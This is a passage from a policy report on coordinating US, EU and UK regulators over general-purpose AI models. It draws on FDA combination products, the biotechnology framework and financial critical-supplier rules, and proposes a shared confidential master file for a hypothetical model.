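Genus's liquid contains barium sulfate, which coats the gut and makes it show up on an X-ray. The FDA agreed that the liquid appeared to meet the definition of a device. It still classified the liquid as a drug, because it wanted to regulate all contrast agents the same way and some of them are not devices.

The FDA claimed that it could choose whether to regulate a device as a device or as a drug, because every device also meets the broad definition of a drug. In *Genus Medical Technologies LLC v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this claim and held that the narrower definition of a device must govern. Congress had written separate rules for devices according to their risk, and those rules would mean little if the FDA could avoid them by calling a device a drug.

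This dispute concerned a single product, but it matters for combination products because the FDA has to classify each part before it can decide which one leads. The ruling stopped the FDA from putting consistency first, but it did not settle where the border between drugs and devices lies. The D.C. Circuit left open whether Genus's liquid was a device at all, since the definition covers an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine" and similar articles, and a drink is not obviously any of these.

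In December 2022 Congress amended the Act so that contrast agents count as drugs, as the FDA had wanted. The court's rule still applies to most other products. The FDA needed a new law to change the result for contrast agents, and legislation is a slow but clear way to correct a classification.

### What made the system work

The FDA has been most punctual on formal requests, where Congress set a penalty for delay. Consultations have recommended dates but no penalty, and most of those in the contractor's sample were late. Appeals against a designation have also been slow. One applicant had been waiting 18 months, and Pink Sheet's *Combo Product Appeals Low In Number, But Lengthy In Decision Time* reports an industry expert's call for time limits. The FDA replied that these decisions have significant implications and need thorough review.

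In the contractor's sample, companies made 46 informal requests and only three formal ones, even though formal requests lead to binding decisions, which give companies certainty. They chose the informal route mainly because it let them talk to the FDA and submit more material. Most companies seem to treat a binding decision as a fallback when informal advice is not enough.

Having all the centers answer to the commissioner also helps, although the published figures don't show how often this settles a disagreement. The centers still had no shared budget or database, and both gaps slowed consultations.

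The assignment rule works well when people can say what a product does for the patient and which part does it, as they can for a stent. Prevor's spray was harder to assign because one liquid did two things at once. The FDA answered Prevor's original request in about two months, but a decision under the right legal test took more than five years and two lawsuits.

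## Coordination between separate agencies

The FDA commissioner can settle a dispute between the agency's drug and device centers. Nobody has the same authority over the FDA, NHTSA and the bank supervisors. The president comes closest, but presidents rarely rule on a single product, and Congress made some agencies, including the Federal Reserve, partly independent of the White House. If two of these agencies disagreed about one AI model, they would have to negotiate, go to court or leave the company to deal with both.

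### Why lawmakers divide authority

The average US law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, quote President Obama's complaint that the Interior Department handles salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department handles them in salt water. They suggest several reasons for such arrangements. Congressional committees want a role for the agencies they oversee. Lawmakers who disagree may split a task as a compromise, expecting two agencies with different aims to settle in between. Other lawmakers want more than one kind of expertise, or think an industry will find two regulators harder to capture than one. Many divisions build up by accident as Congress passes successive laws.

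Members of Congress will probably resist coordination between agencies if it undoes a deliberate compromise, but may welcome it if nobody planned the division of authority. The division over AI models looks accidental, because most of the laws involved are older than the models.

Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging the agencies would solve the problem. A merger can destroy the specialized knowledge that made separate agencies useful, and it creates new boundaries between agencies. After Congress put much of the authority over intelligence agencies under one director, that director still had to coordinate with the Defense Department's intelligence units.

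### Consultation, agreements, joint rules and the president

Freeman and Rossi order consultation laws by how much they demand of the deciding agency, from those that merely invite it to consult other agencies to those that give another agency a veto.

| What the deciding agency must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but it may consult | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may ask other agencies about a pesticide application |
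| Consult | Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials about major actions that could threaten protected species |
| Reply in public | The EPA must publish the Agriculture Department's timely comments on its pesticide rules, with a response |
| Follow the advice unless it can justify refusing | The energy regulator may reject other agencies' recommendations on a hydropower license only if they conflict with its legal duties |
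| Obtain consent | The Interior Department needs the EPA's agreement before it issues rules on coal-mining waste |

A requirement can be stronger in practice than its wording suggests. Wildlife officials formally give only advice, but an agency that ignores it risks penalties and defeat in court, so the advice can work as a veto.

Agencies also sign memorandums of understanding, which are short agreements about who does what. In 1954 the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission agreed that normally only one of them would take action against a company over a prescription-drug advertisement. Nine agencies later agreed to review proposed power lines together, with one agency in the lead and a single environmental record. These agreements take little effort to make and are easy to change, but courts generally can't enforce them, so an agency can usually stop cooperating.

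In a joint rule, two agencies write their requirements together. The EPA limits greenhouse gases from cars and NHTSA sets fuel-economy standards, so carmakers faced two sets of overlapping rules, since a car that burns less fuel also emits less carbon dioxide. Around 2010 the agencies formed joint technical teams, pooled their data and examined each other's methods of estimating costs and benefits. NHTSA revised parts of its model after seeing new EPA research, but each agency kept its own model and legal authority. This approach would be harder to repeat for AI, because a dose of insulin and a borrower's chance of default have no common measurement like fuel use.

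Presidents can coordinate rules through the White House office that reviews important ones. The office sends drafts to other agencies, which can object or suggest changes. Freeman and Rossi point out that this happens late, when the agency that wrote the draft may no longer be open to persuasion. In February 2025 an executive order extended the review to independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The review covers rules, not decisions about individual products, so it would not settle a disagreement over one cleared insulin app.

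Coordination takes staff time. Freeman and Rossi argue that this should be weighed against the problems of leaving agencies uncoordinated, including duplicated work and contradictory instructions. They add that someone must have the power to settle the matter when agencies refuse to cooperate.

### When overlap is deliberate

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in a 2006 article that Congress can have good reasons to give two agencies the same job, and *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) restates the argument. Congress decides how many agencies have authority over a subject and whether their authority covers all of it. Jurisdictions overlap when two agencies can act. Gersen uses the term "underlap" for the gap described at the beginning of this report, where neither agency can act.

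Overlapping authority can make agencies compete. If Congress gives two agencies authority over a subject and later favors the one that has learned more about it, both have a reason to build expertise. Congress may leave the boundary between their jurisdictions vague to encourage this. A second agency also serves as a backup if the first fails.

If two agencies each miss a serious fault in 10 percent of their reviews, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 1 percent of the time. But officials may relax if they expect someone else to catch the problem. If each agency's miss rate rises to 40 percent, both will miss the fault in 16 percent of cases, which is worse than the 10 percent for one careful agency. Gersen discusses a model by the political scientist Michael Ting in which a second agency helps when the agencies' aims differ greatly from those of Congress. When their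 aims are close to those of Congress, the agencies may rely on each other's work and produce a worse result.

The 1 percent figure also depends on the agencies using different evidence. If a medical reviewer and a bank examiner both rely on the same description from a model's developer, they can easily miss the same fault.

### The costs of overlap

In *Overlapping Agency Jurisdiction*, Business Roundtable, a lobby group for the heads of large US companies, objects to the cost of repeated inspections and requests for data. The group's members would benefit from lighter oversight, but the expense is real, and it is hardest on small firms that can't spread it over many products.

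Gersen accepts several of the objections. Two agencies may interpret one law differently, or race to interpret it first. Shared authority can also make it harder for voters to know whom to blame. Shah (2018) writes in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that laws forcing agencies to coordinate may also blur responsibility within the executive branch and weaken the president's control.

Less overlap can also be risky. US banks can partly choose their supervisor by choosing a federal or a state charter. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) suggests that Congress should have considered more overlap after the financial crisis, so that a bank could not escape to the weakest supervisor.

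The most expensive outcome is a lawsuit between agencies. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes one between two independent agencies, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees energy markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures. In 2011 the energy regulator fined a trader $30 million for manipulating the natural-gas market through futures trades made in 2006. The futures regulator sided with the trader in court, arguing that only it had authority over those trades. The D.C. Circuit agreed in 2013.

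Congress had tried to prevent such disputes. In 2010 it gave the two regulators 180 days to sign an agreement on their jurisdictions, and they signed one in January 2014, about three years late. Congress set no automatic consequence for missing this deadline, whereas the FDA faces one if it misses its 60-day deadline for assigning combination products.

### Biotechnology under three agencies

The closest US precedent for regulating AI across sectors is the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. The White House science office published it in 1986, and the government updated it in 1992 and 2017, according to the Federal Register (2026). Like AI, genetic engineering can be used in many products, and the government decided to regulate those products under existing laws.

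The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) describes how three agencies divide the work. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) examines risks to plant health. The EPA regulates pesticides, including those a modified plant produces in its own tissues. The FDA oversees the safety of food and animal feed. The 1986 text was meant to put each use under one agency where possible, and to name a lead agency where several had to take part. In practice, an insect-resistant crop still involves all three agencies, each addressing a different question.

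StarLink, a corn modified to kill caterpillars, went through all three in 1998.

| Agency | Question | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDA | Could it become a pest or harm other plants? | Field trials; comparison with ordinary corn | Free to grow without USDA permits |
| EPA | Is its insect-killing protein safe for people and the environment? | Toxicity, digestion and allergy data | Approved for animal feed and industry, but not for human food |
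| FDA | Is the crop otherwise comparable to ordinary corn as food and feed? | Composition and nutrition, supplied voluntarily | No further questions |

The EPA kept StarLink out of human food because the protein broke down slowly in digestion tests, as some food allergens do. The agency could not rule out an allergy, although it had no evidence of one.

In September 2000 campaigners announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products, and the maker gave up its EPA approval. Health officials later tested blood from people who had reported reactions and found no sign of an allergy to the protein.

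The agencies' decisions were consistent with one another, but the restriction to animal feed was hard to maintain because it depended on farmers and grain elevators keeping apart two kinds of corn that look the same. The EPA later said it would stop approving crops for feed alone. A restriction on an AI model may be equally hard to maintain if approved and forbidden uses run through the same interface.

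The three-way division still applies. *APHIS Requests Comment on Petition to Deregulate Insect-Resistant Soybean* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that USDA sought comments in August 2026 on a petition to free an insect-resistant soybean from its rules. The EPA regulates pesticides that plants produce, and the FDA oversees the food.

The genetically engineered American chestnut that USDA deregulated on August 28, 2026, illustrates another difficulty. An imported fungus had killed billions of American chestnuts, and a New York state college added a wheat gene that helps the tree survive it. In 2020 the college asked USDA to deregulate a version called Darling 58. In 2023 researchers found that trees they had been studying as Darling 58 were actually Darling 54, which has the same gene in a different place in the genome, so the college had to revise its petition.

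According to *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (Bergeson, 2026), USDA concluded that Darling 54 was unlikely to pose a greater plant-pest risk than an unmodified chestnut. The decision removed USDA's restrictions but left the EPA's and FDA's authority unchanged. USDA's rules call for an answer within 180 days of a complete petition, but the decision on the tree took about six years, partly because of the mix-up. The same mistake would be easy to make with an AI model released in several versions under similar names.

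### Criticism and changes since 2020

The framework is supposed to judge a product by its characteristics and risks, whatever method produced it. USDA's rules fit this principle badly. They cover plants that contain genetic material from a plant pest, so a developer who avoids such material may avoid review. In 2011 USDA said it had no authority over a weedkiller-resistant bluegrass because its maker had not used a plant pest.

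In 2020 USDA adopted a rule that exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced and screened others by risk. The new reviews took about 41 days on average, according to the Congressional Research Service. Corn growers liked the changes and wanted more. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most modified plants would "escape any oversight", and a grain-industry group feared the rule would disrupt trade. Foreign buyers may reject a shipment if they can't tell what is in it, so some companies want more disclosure than the law requires.

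In December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the rule. USDA went back to its older regulations, under which developers again have to petition for each new modification of a regulated plant. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* reports that on May 15, 2026, the department asked the public how it should regulate in future. According to Bergeson & Campbell, USDA also plans a rule that would exempt plants and microbes the EPA already regulates. This would reduce duplication, but nobody would check for plant-pest risks unless the EPA did so in its own review.

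The other agencies changed their rules separately. In 2023 the EPA exempted some low-risk pesticides that plants produce, and in 2024 the FDA confirmed that its consultations on modified plants would stay voluntary. Because each agency acts under its own law, the 2024 court ruling affected only USDA. This separation limits the effect of one agency's loss in court, but the agencies' rules can easily become inconsistent.

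Biotechnology developers have complained about this for years. When the EPA, FDA, and USDA asked for comments, commenters often asked for clearer rules and better coordination, according to ISAAA's *FDA, EPA, and USDA Release New Documents on Biotechnology Regulation* (2023). The agencies' reform plan responded to such comments. The EPA lists an agreement to share more information about modified microbes and a pilot project for a website that would tell developers which agency may regulate their product, which was still hard to work out after almost four decades of the framework.

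The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, thinks the agencies have done much of what they can under current law. It wants Congress to cut unnecessary requirements and give regulators more resources (NSCEB, 2026). The commission's main concern is American competitiveness, so it emphasizes delay. Supporters of the existing laws can reply that the framework let regulation begin in 1986 without waiting for Congress to agree on a new statute.

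### The EU's division between models and uses

The EU passed a new law, the AI Act, under which the European Commission oversees general-purpose models through its AI Office. For most uses of AI, the Act is meant to keep companies under the national regulators they already deal with.

An insulin app would probably need approval from a notified body, a testing organization authorized by a government. The notified body would assess the app under both the AI Act and medical-device law in one procedure. If a system scores people for loans, its provider, which may be the bank itself, carries out the assessment, and the country's financial supervisor normally enforces the Act. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's safety requirements into account when it writes rules for those industries.

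Product makers depend on the documentation that the EU AI Act requires from the model's developer. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains that product makers might use it to assess risks and then write their own instructions for the hospital or bank. The quality of that documentation limits how good their assessments and instructions can be.

It is less clear who owes this information when a company trains an existing model further. Teichmann calls for guidance on when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. Under a rough test the Commission had offered in July 2025, this happens when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Few companies that adapt a frontier model will come near that threshold. But even a small amount of training can change a model's medical answers, so the test is a poor measure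 of safety.

If a national authority is investigating a high-risk product and can't obtain information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office. The office must supply any relevant information within 30 days. This power is useful to a medical regulator that has no authority over an American developer, although the AI Office decides what is relevant.

The Commission can also settle some disputes between countries. If one country restricts an AI product and another objects, the Commission normally has six months to decide whether the restriction was justified. The Act has no equivalent procedure for a medical authority and a financial supervisor in the same country, but they would seldom be judging the same product.

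### Amendments to the AI Act

The rules for high-risk uses were originally due to apply to loan scoring and similar systems from August 2, 2026, and to regulated products a year later. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. It also proposed giving the AI Office sole oversight of many systems whose developer also built the underlying model.

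In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates. Rules for uses such as loan scoring would apply from December 2, 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. They also agreed that machinery rules would cover AI in machines, without separate requirements under the AI Act. Medical devices would stay directly under the Act, but the Commission could limit the Act's requirements where a product law already had similar ones.

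A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 goes further. It would move medical devices into the same group as cars and aircraft under the AI Act, so the Act would affect devices mainly through later changes to medical law. The AI Office would still supervise the general-purpose model inside a device.

Device makers favor the move because medical law already requires them to manage risks, prove performance and monitor products after sale. They fear paying twice to document the same work and waiting longer for notified bodies that are already busy. Critics reply that medical law was not written for machine learning. The AI Act has specific requirements for training data, record-keeping and human oversight, and patients could lose these protections until the Commission wrote equivalents into medical law.

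The Act already allows one assessment and one set of documents, which weakens the complaint about duplication. The argument about delay is stronger, because a single procedure saves little time if few notified bodies are qualified to carry it out. But this shortage is a reason to postpone the requirements or train more assessors, and it doesn't show that medical law alone is enough.

### The UK's forum of regulators

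The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies mainly on existing regulators. Four of them, the competition, data-protection, communications and financial-conduct authorities, belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The first three founded the forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) joined in 2021. The forum has no legal powers of its own and can't overrule a member.

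In April 2024 the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum opened an advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, as a one-year pilot with £2 million of government funding. A company could ask a question that concerned at least two of the forum's four regulators and receive one joint answer. For example, a bank that wanted to use customers' messages to train a lending assistant could ask about data protection and financial rules together. The advice was informal and did not bind the regulators.

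The forum published anonymous summaries of some answers, which let other companies learn from them. The summaries show that four regulators can agree on advice, but not whether companies brought products to market sooner or made fewer mistakes. Companies that expected an unwelcome answer also had little reason to ask.

Neither the medicines and devices regulator nor the agency that approves vehicles is a member. A firm that wanted to sell an insulin app would have to seek advice elsewhere, such as from a separate service that health regulators run for AI. A company that used one model for insulin, loans and cars would therefore have no single place to go. The government's model testers at AISI could not fill the role either, because AISI has no power to keep a model off the market. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost every body that evaluates models similarly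 lacks the power to act on its findings.

### Critical suppliers to finance

Britain has a more forceful tool for finance. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (part of the Bank) and the Financial Conduct Authority can then supervise the services it provides to financial firms. The detailed rules took effect on January 1, 2025.

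The regulators can require a designated supplier to test how it would cope with a serious disruption, report major incidents and give information to the firms that depend on it. These requirements partly address a problem described in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026). A bank may not know about a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier hasn't noticed it, or because it appears only when several companies' technologies interact. Disclosure helps with the first cause, and joint testing might help with the third.

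Reed and colleagues would leave the regulated firm with the main responsibility but extend regulation to the companies that create the risk. Microsoft, a large cloud supplier, helped fund their research. Reed and colleagues also quote an FCA review that warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who was responsible for the outcomes of AI decisions.

The critical-supplier rules are meant to keep services running. They would help if an outage cut off a model used by fifty banks, but would be much less useful if the model stayed online and produced unfair loan decisions. Designation also depends on a supplier's importance to finance, so the rules would not cover a developer whose model mattered greatly to hospitals but little to banks.

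In January 2026, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any company under the rules and urged it to designate the most important AI and cloud providers. The EU, which has a similar system for finance, moved faster. In November 2025, its financial authorities named 19 critical technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none that was mainly an AI developer. One of three EU financial authorities serves as "lead overseer" for each supplier, so a company that supplies banks, insurers and investment firms does not face three separate oversight programs.

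### Who decides, by when and on what evidence

These arrangements differ most in what happens when cooperation fails.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Deadline | Is evidence shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA combination products | The lead center; the commissioner if centers can't agree | 60 days to assign a formal request | Yes, usually in one application |
| US biotechnology | Each agency on its own question | Separate for each agency | Partly; each review has its own requirements |
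| EU AI Act | The AI Office for models; product or financial authorities for uses | 30 days for the AI Office to answer a request for information | On request between authorities; developers must also inform product makers |
| UK forum | Each regulator | None that binds the members | When members agree |
| UK critical suppliers | The Treasury designates; financial regulators supervise | None for designation | Among financial regulators, and partly with client firms |

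Joint US bank guidance, which three agencies can issue only if they all agree, most resembles the UK forum. Such voluntary cooperation works when the members want much the same thing, but it doesn't protect a company when they disagree. The dispute over gas futures suggests that even an order from Congress may not be enough if agencies face no consequence for delay.

The biotechnology framework has the longest record. It quickly brought a new technology under existing laws and let specialists judge the risks they understood. But its agencies have struggled to keep their rules consistent and to explain to developers which ones apply. The StarLink recall also exposed a weakness that three completed reviews had not prevented.

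Only the EU combines direct authority over the model with a legal route for a product regulator to obtain information about it. In principle, that makes its system the best suited to a model with many uses. Product regulators will rarely need the 30-day route until the high-risk rules apply. Under the May agreement, that will be December 2027 for a loan system and August 2028 for a medical device.

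## A confidential file on the model that several regulators can use

American product regulators have no equivalent of the EU's 30-day route to information about a model. But the FDA has long used master files, which let it examine a supplier's confidential information without sharing it with the supplier's customers. In August 2026, the FDA asked whether developers of general-purpose models could submit master files too.

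### How a master file works

A drug company that buys gel capsules may need to show the FDA what is in them, but the capsule maker may not want its customer to have the recipe. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, used this comparison in MedTech Dive. The capsule maker can send the recipe straight to the FDA and give the drug company a letter allowing the agency to consult the recipe. The drug company then puts the letter in its application without seeing the recipe itself.

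The FDA does not approve or reject a drug master file. Its reviewers normally read one only when an application cites it, and then ask whether the capsule suits that drug. (The agency does check some files on active ingredients for completeness before a generic-drug company cites them.) If reviewers find a problem, they send the details to the supplier and tell the drug company only that the file is deficient, so the company may have to wait for a fix without knowing what is wrong.

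Suppliers to device makers have a similar system. According to the FDA's *Device Master Files*, a file can describe a material, a subassembly, a factory or a sterilization process, or it can contain study data. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) defines a master file as a "reference source". Several of the FDA's rules would matter for a model:

- The supplier can limit its letter to one device. Once the FDA has used the file and approved the device, the supplier cannot withdraw permission.
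- The supplier needs to warn customers before it changes its product or process. Otherwise, a customer could end up selling a device that differs from the one the FDA approved.
- An incomplete or inaccurate file can harm the customer's application, and the FDA may inspect the supplier.
- The file must contain something that could reasonably count as a trade secret or confidential business information. A system card that a developer has already published would not qualify by itself.

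### The FDA's proposal for models

The FDA's August discussion paper suggests that model developers could use this existing program voluntarily. Lenz thinks the paper's premarket ideas generally fit the agency's existing processes. Innolitics and Hall Render list what the FDA might want in such a file. The right-hand column gives hypothetical uses in a review of the Larch insulin app.

| Information in the file | What a reviewer could do with it |
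|---|---|
| Architecture | See how the model's parts fit together |
| Origin of the training data | Ask whether the model has already seen the test questions |
| Supported uses and known limits | Check whether the developer advises against dosing decisions |
| Medical failures | Choose test cases that target them, such as confused units |
| Benchmark results by patient group | Ask for more tests where the model does worse |
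| Safeguards | Find out whether a filter could block a question about an overdose |
| Commitments to announce updates | Judge whether the app's maker will have time to retest |
| Availability of audit logs | Know whether anyone could reconstruct a harmful conversation |

Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not authorize the model for any medical use. Device makers would still have to show that their own products are safe and effective.

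This arrangement can leave the insulin firm responsible for a danger it doesn't know about. Suppose the file shows that Larch sometimes confuses the two common units for blood glucose. The FDA's reviewer can read this but the firm can't. The reviewer could ask for extra tests of unit conversion, but the request would reveal part of the confidential information.

### What would induce developers to file

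The FDA asks what would make a voluntary file useful when developers have little reason to disclose anything. The program alone has not given them enough incentive. Innolitics says the FDA's minutes from a 2024 meeting already suggested a master file for a model used as a component of another company's device.

A developer might create a file to help sales. Innolitics thinks one could set a developer apart from its competitors. Suppliers of physical materials already advertise their master files. Formlabs, which sells 3D printers, promises device makers that its files will lower costs and speed up approval. But medical customers may matter much less to the developer of a general-purpose model.

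If a file costs $500,000 a year to maintain and the developer keeps 25 cents of every dollar of sales, the file pays for itself when it brings in $2 million a year in extra sales. Neither sum is likely to determine whether a large developer keeps such a file. It may worry more about creating a written list of its model's medical failures, since an injured patient's lawyers could later try to obtain it.

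The FDA could increase the pressure by asking for more evidence when a device's model has no file. This would be fair in one sense, because reviewers would know less about the model. But small device makers would have to produce the extra evidence, and they are the customers least able to make a developer cooperate.

### Responses from industry, hospitals and patients

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which commented on the August paper, represents both model developers and device makers. It wants evaluations to show where a system is reliable, where it isn't and what remains uncertain, which would be easier with the developer's help. It also wants the FDA to write evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. Common standards would make master files more useful, because a reviewer can't compare two developers' medical scores if each chose its own test.

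CTA (2025), a technology trade association whose members include developers of large language models, had supported clearer FDA expectations in comments on earlier guidance. Supporting clearer expectations is a much smaller step than offering to disclose a model's weaknesses.

Device makers differ over how much they need from the FDA. UpDoc's chief executive praised the August paper in an interview with MedTech Dive and warned that companies could face a patchwork of rules without the agency's leadership. The head of Aidoc, which is developing a tool to draft radiology reports, called guidance on generative AI helpful but not critical.

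Hospitals and doctors want developers to answer for the safety of their tools, Vaidya reports. Many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate or monitor AI themselves, according to comments on an earlier consultation covered by Healthcare Dive. A master file would only partly meet the demand for developer responsibility, because the developer would share what it knows but the device maker would keep the legal duty. After the FDA's November 2024 meeting, the American College of Radiology asked for more direct help in the form of draft guidance on evaluating and monitoring the models themselves, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*.

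The policy director of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight, whether or not companies market them for health. A master file cannot address that concern, because FDA reviewers open one only when a device maker cites it in an application, and a company that sells an ordinary chatbot never submits an application.

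### EU documents and bank contracts

The EU already requires developers to provide much of the information that the FDA would only invite them to provide. Under the AI Act, developers must give product makers documents that cover, among other things, the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the permitted size and format of inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. Many free, open-source models are exempt.

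The AI Office can request a longer set of documents that also covers the training process and, for models with systemic risk, the developer's test results. The EU's voluntary code of practice puts all this in one form, which labels each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or product makers. Developers that sign the transparency chapter also promise to answer reasonable requests from product makers within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

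The insulin firm would learn from these documents how long a message Larch can read. The documents might not mention that Larch mishandles decimal points, because the Act does not specifically require them to cover failures in medicine.

Banks depend on contracts instead. Joint guidance from 2023 suggests that banks negotiate audit rights, performance measures and notice of important changes. It adds that some banks have little bargaining power and may do better by negotiating as a group. Hall Render recommends that companies using AI in healthcare review similar terms, along with version control and plans for incidents. The FDA is also asking whether contracts could help device makers detect model updates, according to Covington.

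| | Proposed FDA file | EU documents | Bank contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer supply it? | No | Yes, with exemptions | Only what it agrees to |
| Who can read it? | The FDA | Product makers; regulators can get more | The bank, and examiners through the bank |
| Does it cover failures in one field? | Yes, in medicine | Not specifically | If the bank negotiates this |
| Does it promise notice before an update? | Possibly | No fixed notice period | If the bank negotiates this |

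A contract can also give a customer rights that a master file does not, such as continued use of an old version. But fifty banks may end up with fifty different contracts. To reduce repetition, many technology suppliers hire an independent auditor and show the same report to all their customers. Those reports usually cover security and operations, so a bank could not learn from them how often Larch misreads a payslip.

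### A common core with sector annexes

The FDA's idea concerns only medical devices. This section extends it to a file that bank supervisors and NHTSA could also use, so the design below is hypothetical except for the laws and existing practices it borrows.

Even within the FDA, one file does not cover every center. Suppliers must send master files for drugs, biological products and food to the appropriate centers, whether or not the device center already has the same information. If a drug company used Larch to decide which trial participants could go home, Larch's developer would have to file again with the drug center.

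The Common Technical Document, a format for drug applications in the United States, the EU, Japan and elsewhere, is a useful precedent. Four of its five modules have a common format, and the first contains information specific to each region. Regulators can use the same material and still reach different decisions. Larch's file could work in much the same way.

| Part | What the developer would describe | Main readers |
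|---|---|---|
| Common core | Version, architecture, training data, general failures, robustness tests, incidents, update policy | All the regulators and product makers |
| Medical annex | Mistakes about doses, units and drug interactions; results by patient group | The FDA and the insulin firm |
| Banking annex | Errors in financial documents; whether training text may reveal what happened to old loans; effects of changing only a name or address | The bank and its examiners |
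| Transport annex | Misheard commands, slow responses, behavior when the connection fails | The carmaker and NHTSA |
| Restricted annex | Dangerous capabilities and known ways around the safeguards | Government model testers |

A file that only a regulator can read suits the FDA, which reviews an application before the product goes on sale, but it would not suit a bank, which has to validate the model itself. Bank examiners would know more about the model than the bank staff responsible for it.

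European drug regulators handle this by dividing a file on an active ingredient into a part that the drug company can read and a restricted part for the authorities. Larch's developer could put the model's error rates in the open part and the details of its training data in the restricted part. This would also help the insulin firm check for mixed-up glucose units before a patient encounters them.

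NHTSA would have little reason to read the file before a car goes on sale, because carmakers certify their own vehicles. But after an unsafe lane change, investigators could use it to work out whether the fault lay in Larch or in the software connecting Larch to the steering.

### Versions and update notices

Everyone who uses the file has to know which version of the model it describes. The name "Larch 3" would be too vague if the developer could replace a filter without changing the name. A fuller label might be "Larch 3.2, filter 7, fallback Larch 2.8". The label should include the fallback model because that model may answer the questions the filter flags as most dangerous.

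The developer could also file a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from all the numbers in the model. Changing even one of those numbers almost certainly changes the hash. An inspector at the developer's data center could therefore confirm that the model in use matches the file without copying it. A bank that uses Larch over the internet can't make this check itself, so it would have to trust the developer or an auditor.

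A useful update notice would list the changes, the parts of the file they affect and the date the old version will stop working. Suppose the developer gives 30 days' notice and keeps the old version running for another 90. If the insulin firm needs a new clearance and the FDA takes 85 days, as it did with UpDoc, the firm has 35 days to test the update and prepare its application.

Not every update would need a clearance. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering several ways to handle device changes, from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to advance authorization. A precise notice would help the manufacturer tell which applied.

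Urgent security patches could not wait 120 days, so the developer might send the notice on the day of the change and correct the file afterward. The system would still rely on the developer to report its own changes. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to face much the same problem with device makers. She told MedTech Dive that the agency may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves".

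### Sharing trade secrets between agencies

The FDA generally could not pass the whole file to bank examiners without the developer's permission. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for an official to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is stricter about manufacturing methods and other trade secrets that the FDA obtains through its regulatory powers. It generally forbids the agency to reveal them outside the health department, except in some court cases and to Congress. The FDA can share other confidential records with federal agencies that agree in writing not to pass them on.

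The FDA has similarly promised DG GROWTH, the European Commission's industry department, not to publish confidential information from the department without written authorization, for example from the owner. A promise like this from the bank agencies might reassure Larch's developer, but it could not override a law that forbids the FDA to share the information.

The developer could solve most of this by giving written consent or by sending the same core to each agency. Filing three copies takes little more work than filing one, but the copies would not be equally protected. Motor-vehicle law lets the Transportation Department publish some confidential information when it decides that safety requires it. State bank supervisors and the California DMV must follow their own states' public-records laws. The developer might therefore send the restricted part only to agencies that need it and can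 protect it.

Even the FDA's confidentiality protection has limits. When the agency decides on a high-risk device, it must publish a detailed summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind its decision. The usual disclosure rules apply to that data, including any from a master file, so the FDA advises suppliers to identify what they consider secret.

### When one agency finds a fault

Suppose an FDA reviewer discovers that Larch ignores decimal commas, which are common in Europe and Latin America, so it reads a patient's report of taking "1,5 units" of insulin as 15 units. Under the practice for drug master files, the FDA would explain the problem to Larch's developer and tell the insulin firm only that the file was deficient. That might be acceptable for a product not yet on sale, but patients may already be using another app built on Larch. The terms of the shared file could require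 the developer to warn every customer and every participating agency within a day.

The bank would then check whether Larch had misread any foreign payslips, while the carmaker would probably have little to do. The FDA could also alert the OCC directly. A tendency to misread commas is unlikely to be a trade secret, and if it counts as confidential business information, the FDA could normally share it under a written agreement.

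The agencies should be free to respond differently. The FDA might refuse to clear the app until the developer fixed Larch, while a bank examiner might accept having an employee check foreign payslips by hand. Automatic suspension across all sectors would be simple, but it could remove a useful product because of a fault that barely affected it.

A shared file could also spread false confidence. If the FDA read the core and cleared the insulin app, a bank might assume that the core was correct, even though the FDA had considered it only for that app.

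Agencies could reduce this risk by rerunning a random sample of the tests in the core. If the developer had misreported 10 percent of a large set of results, a check of 30 would have only about a 4 percent chance of missing every error (0.9³⁰). If it had misreported 1 percent, that chance would be about 74 percent. Rerunning the tests can't reveal a failure that the developer left out of the file, so the agencies would also need to compare the file with incidents customers report.

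## Whether frontier models could have a lead regulator

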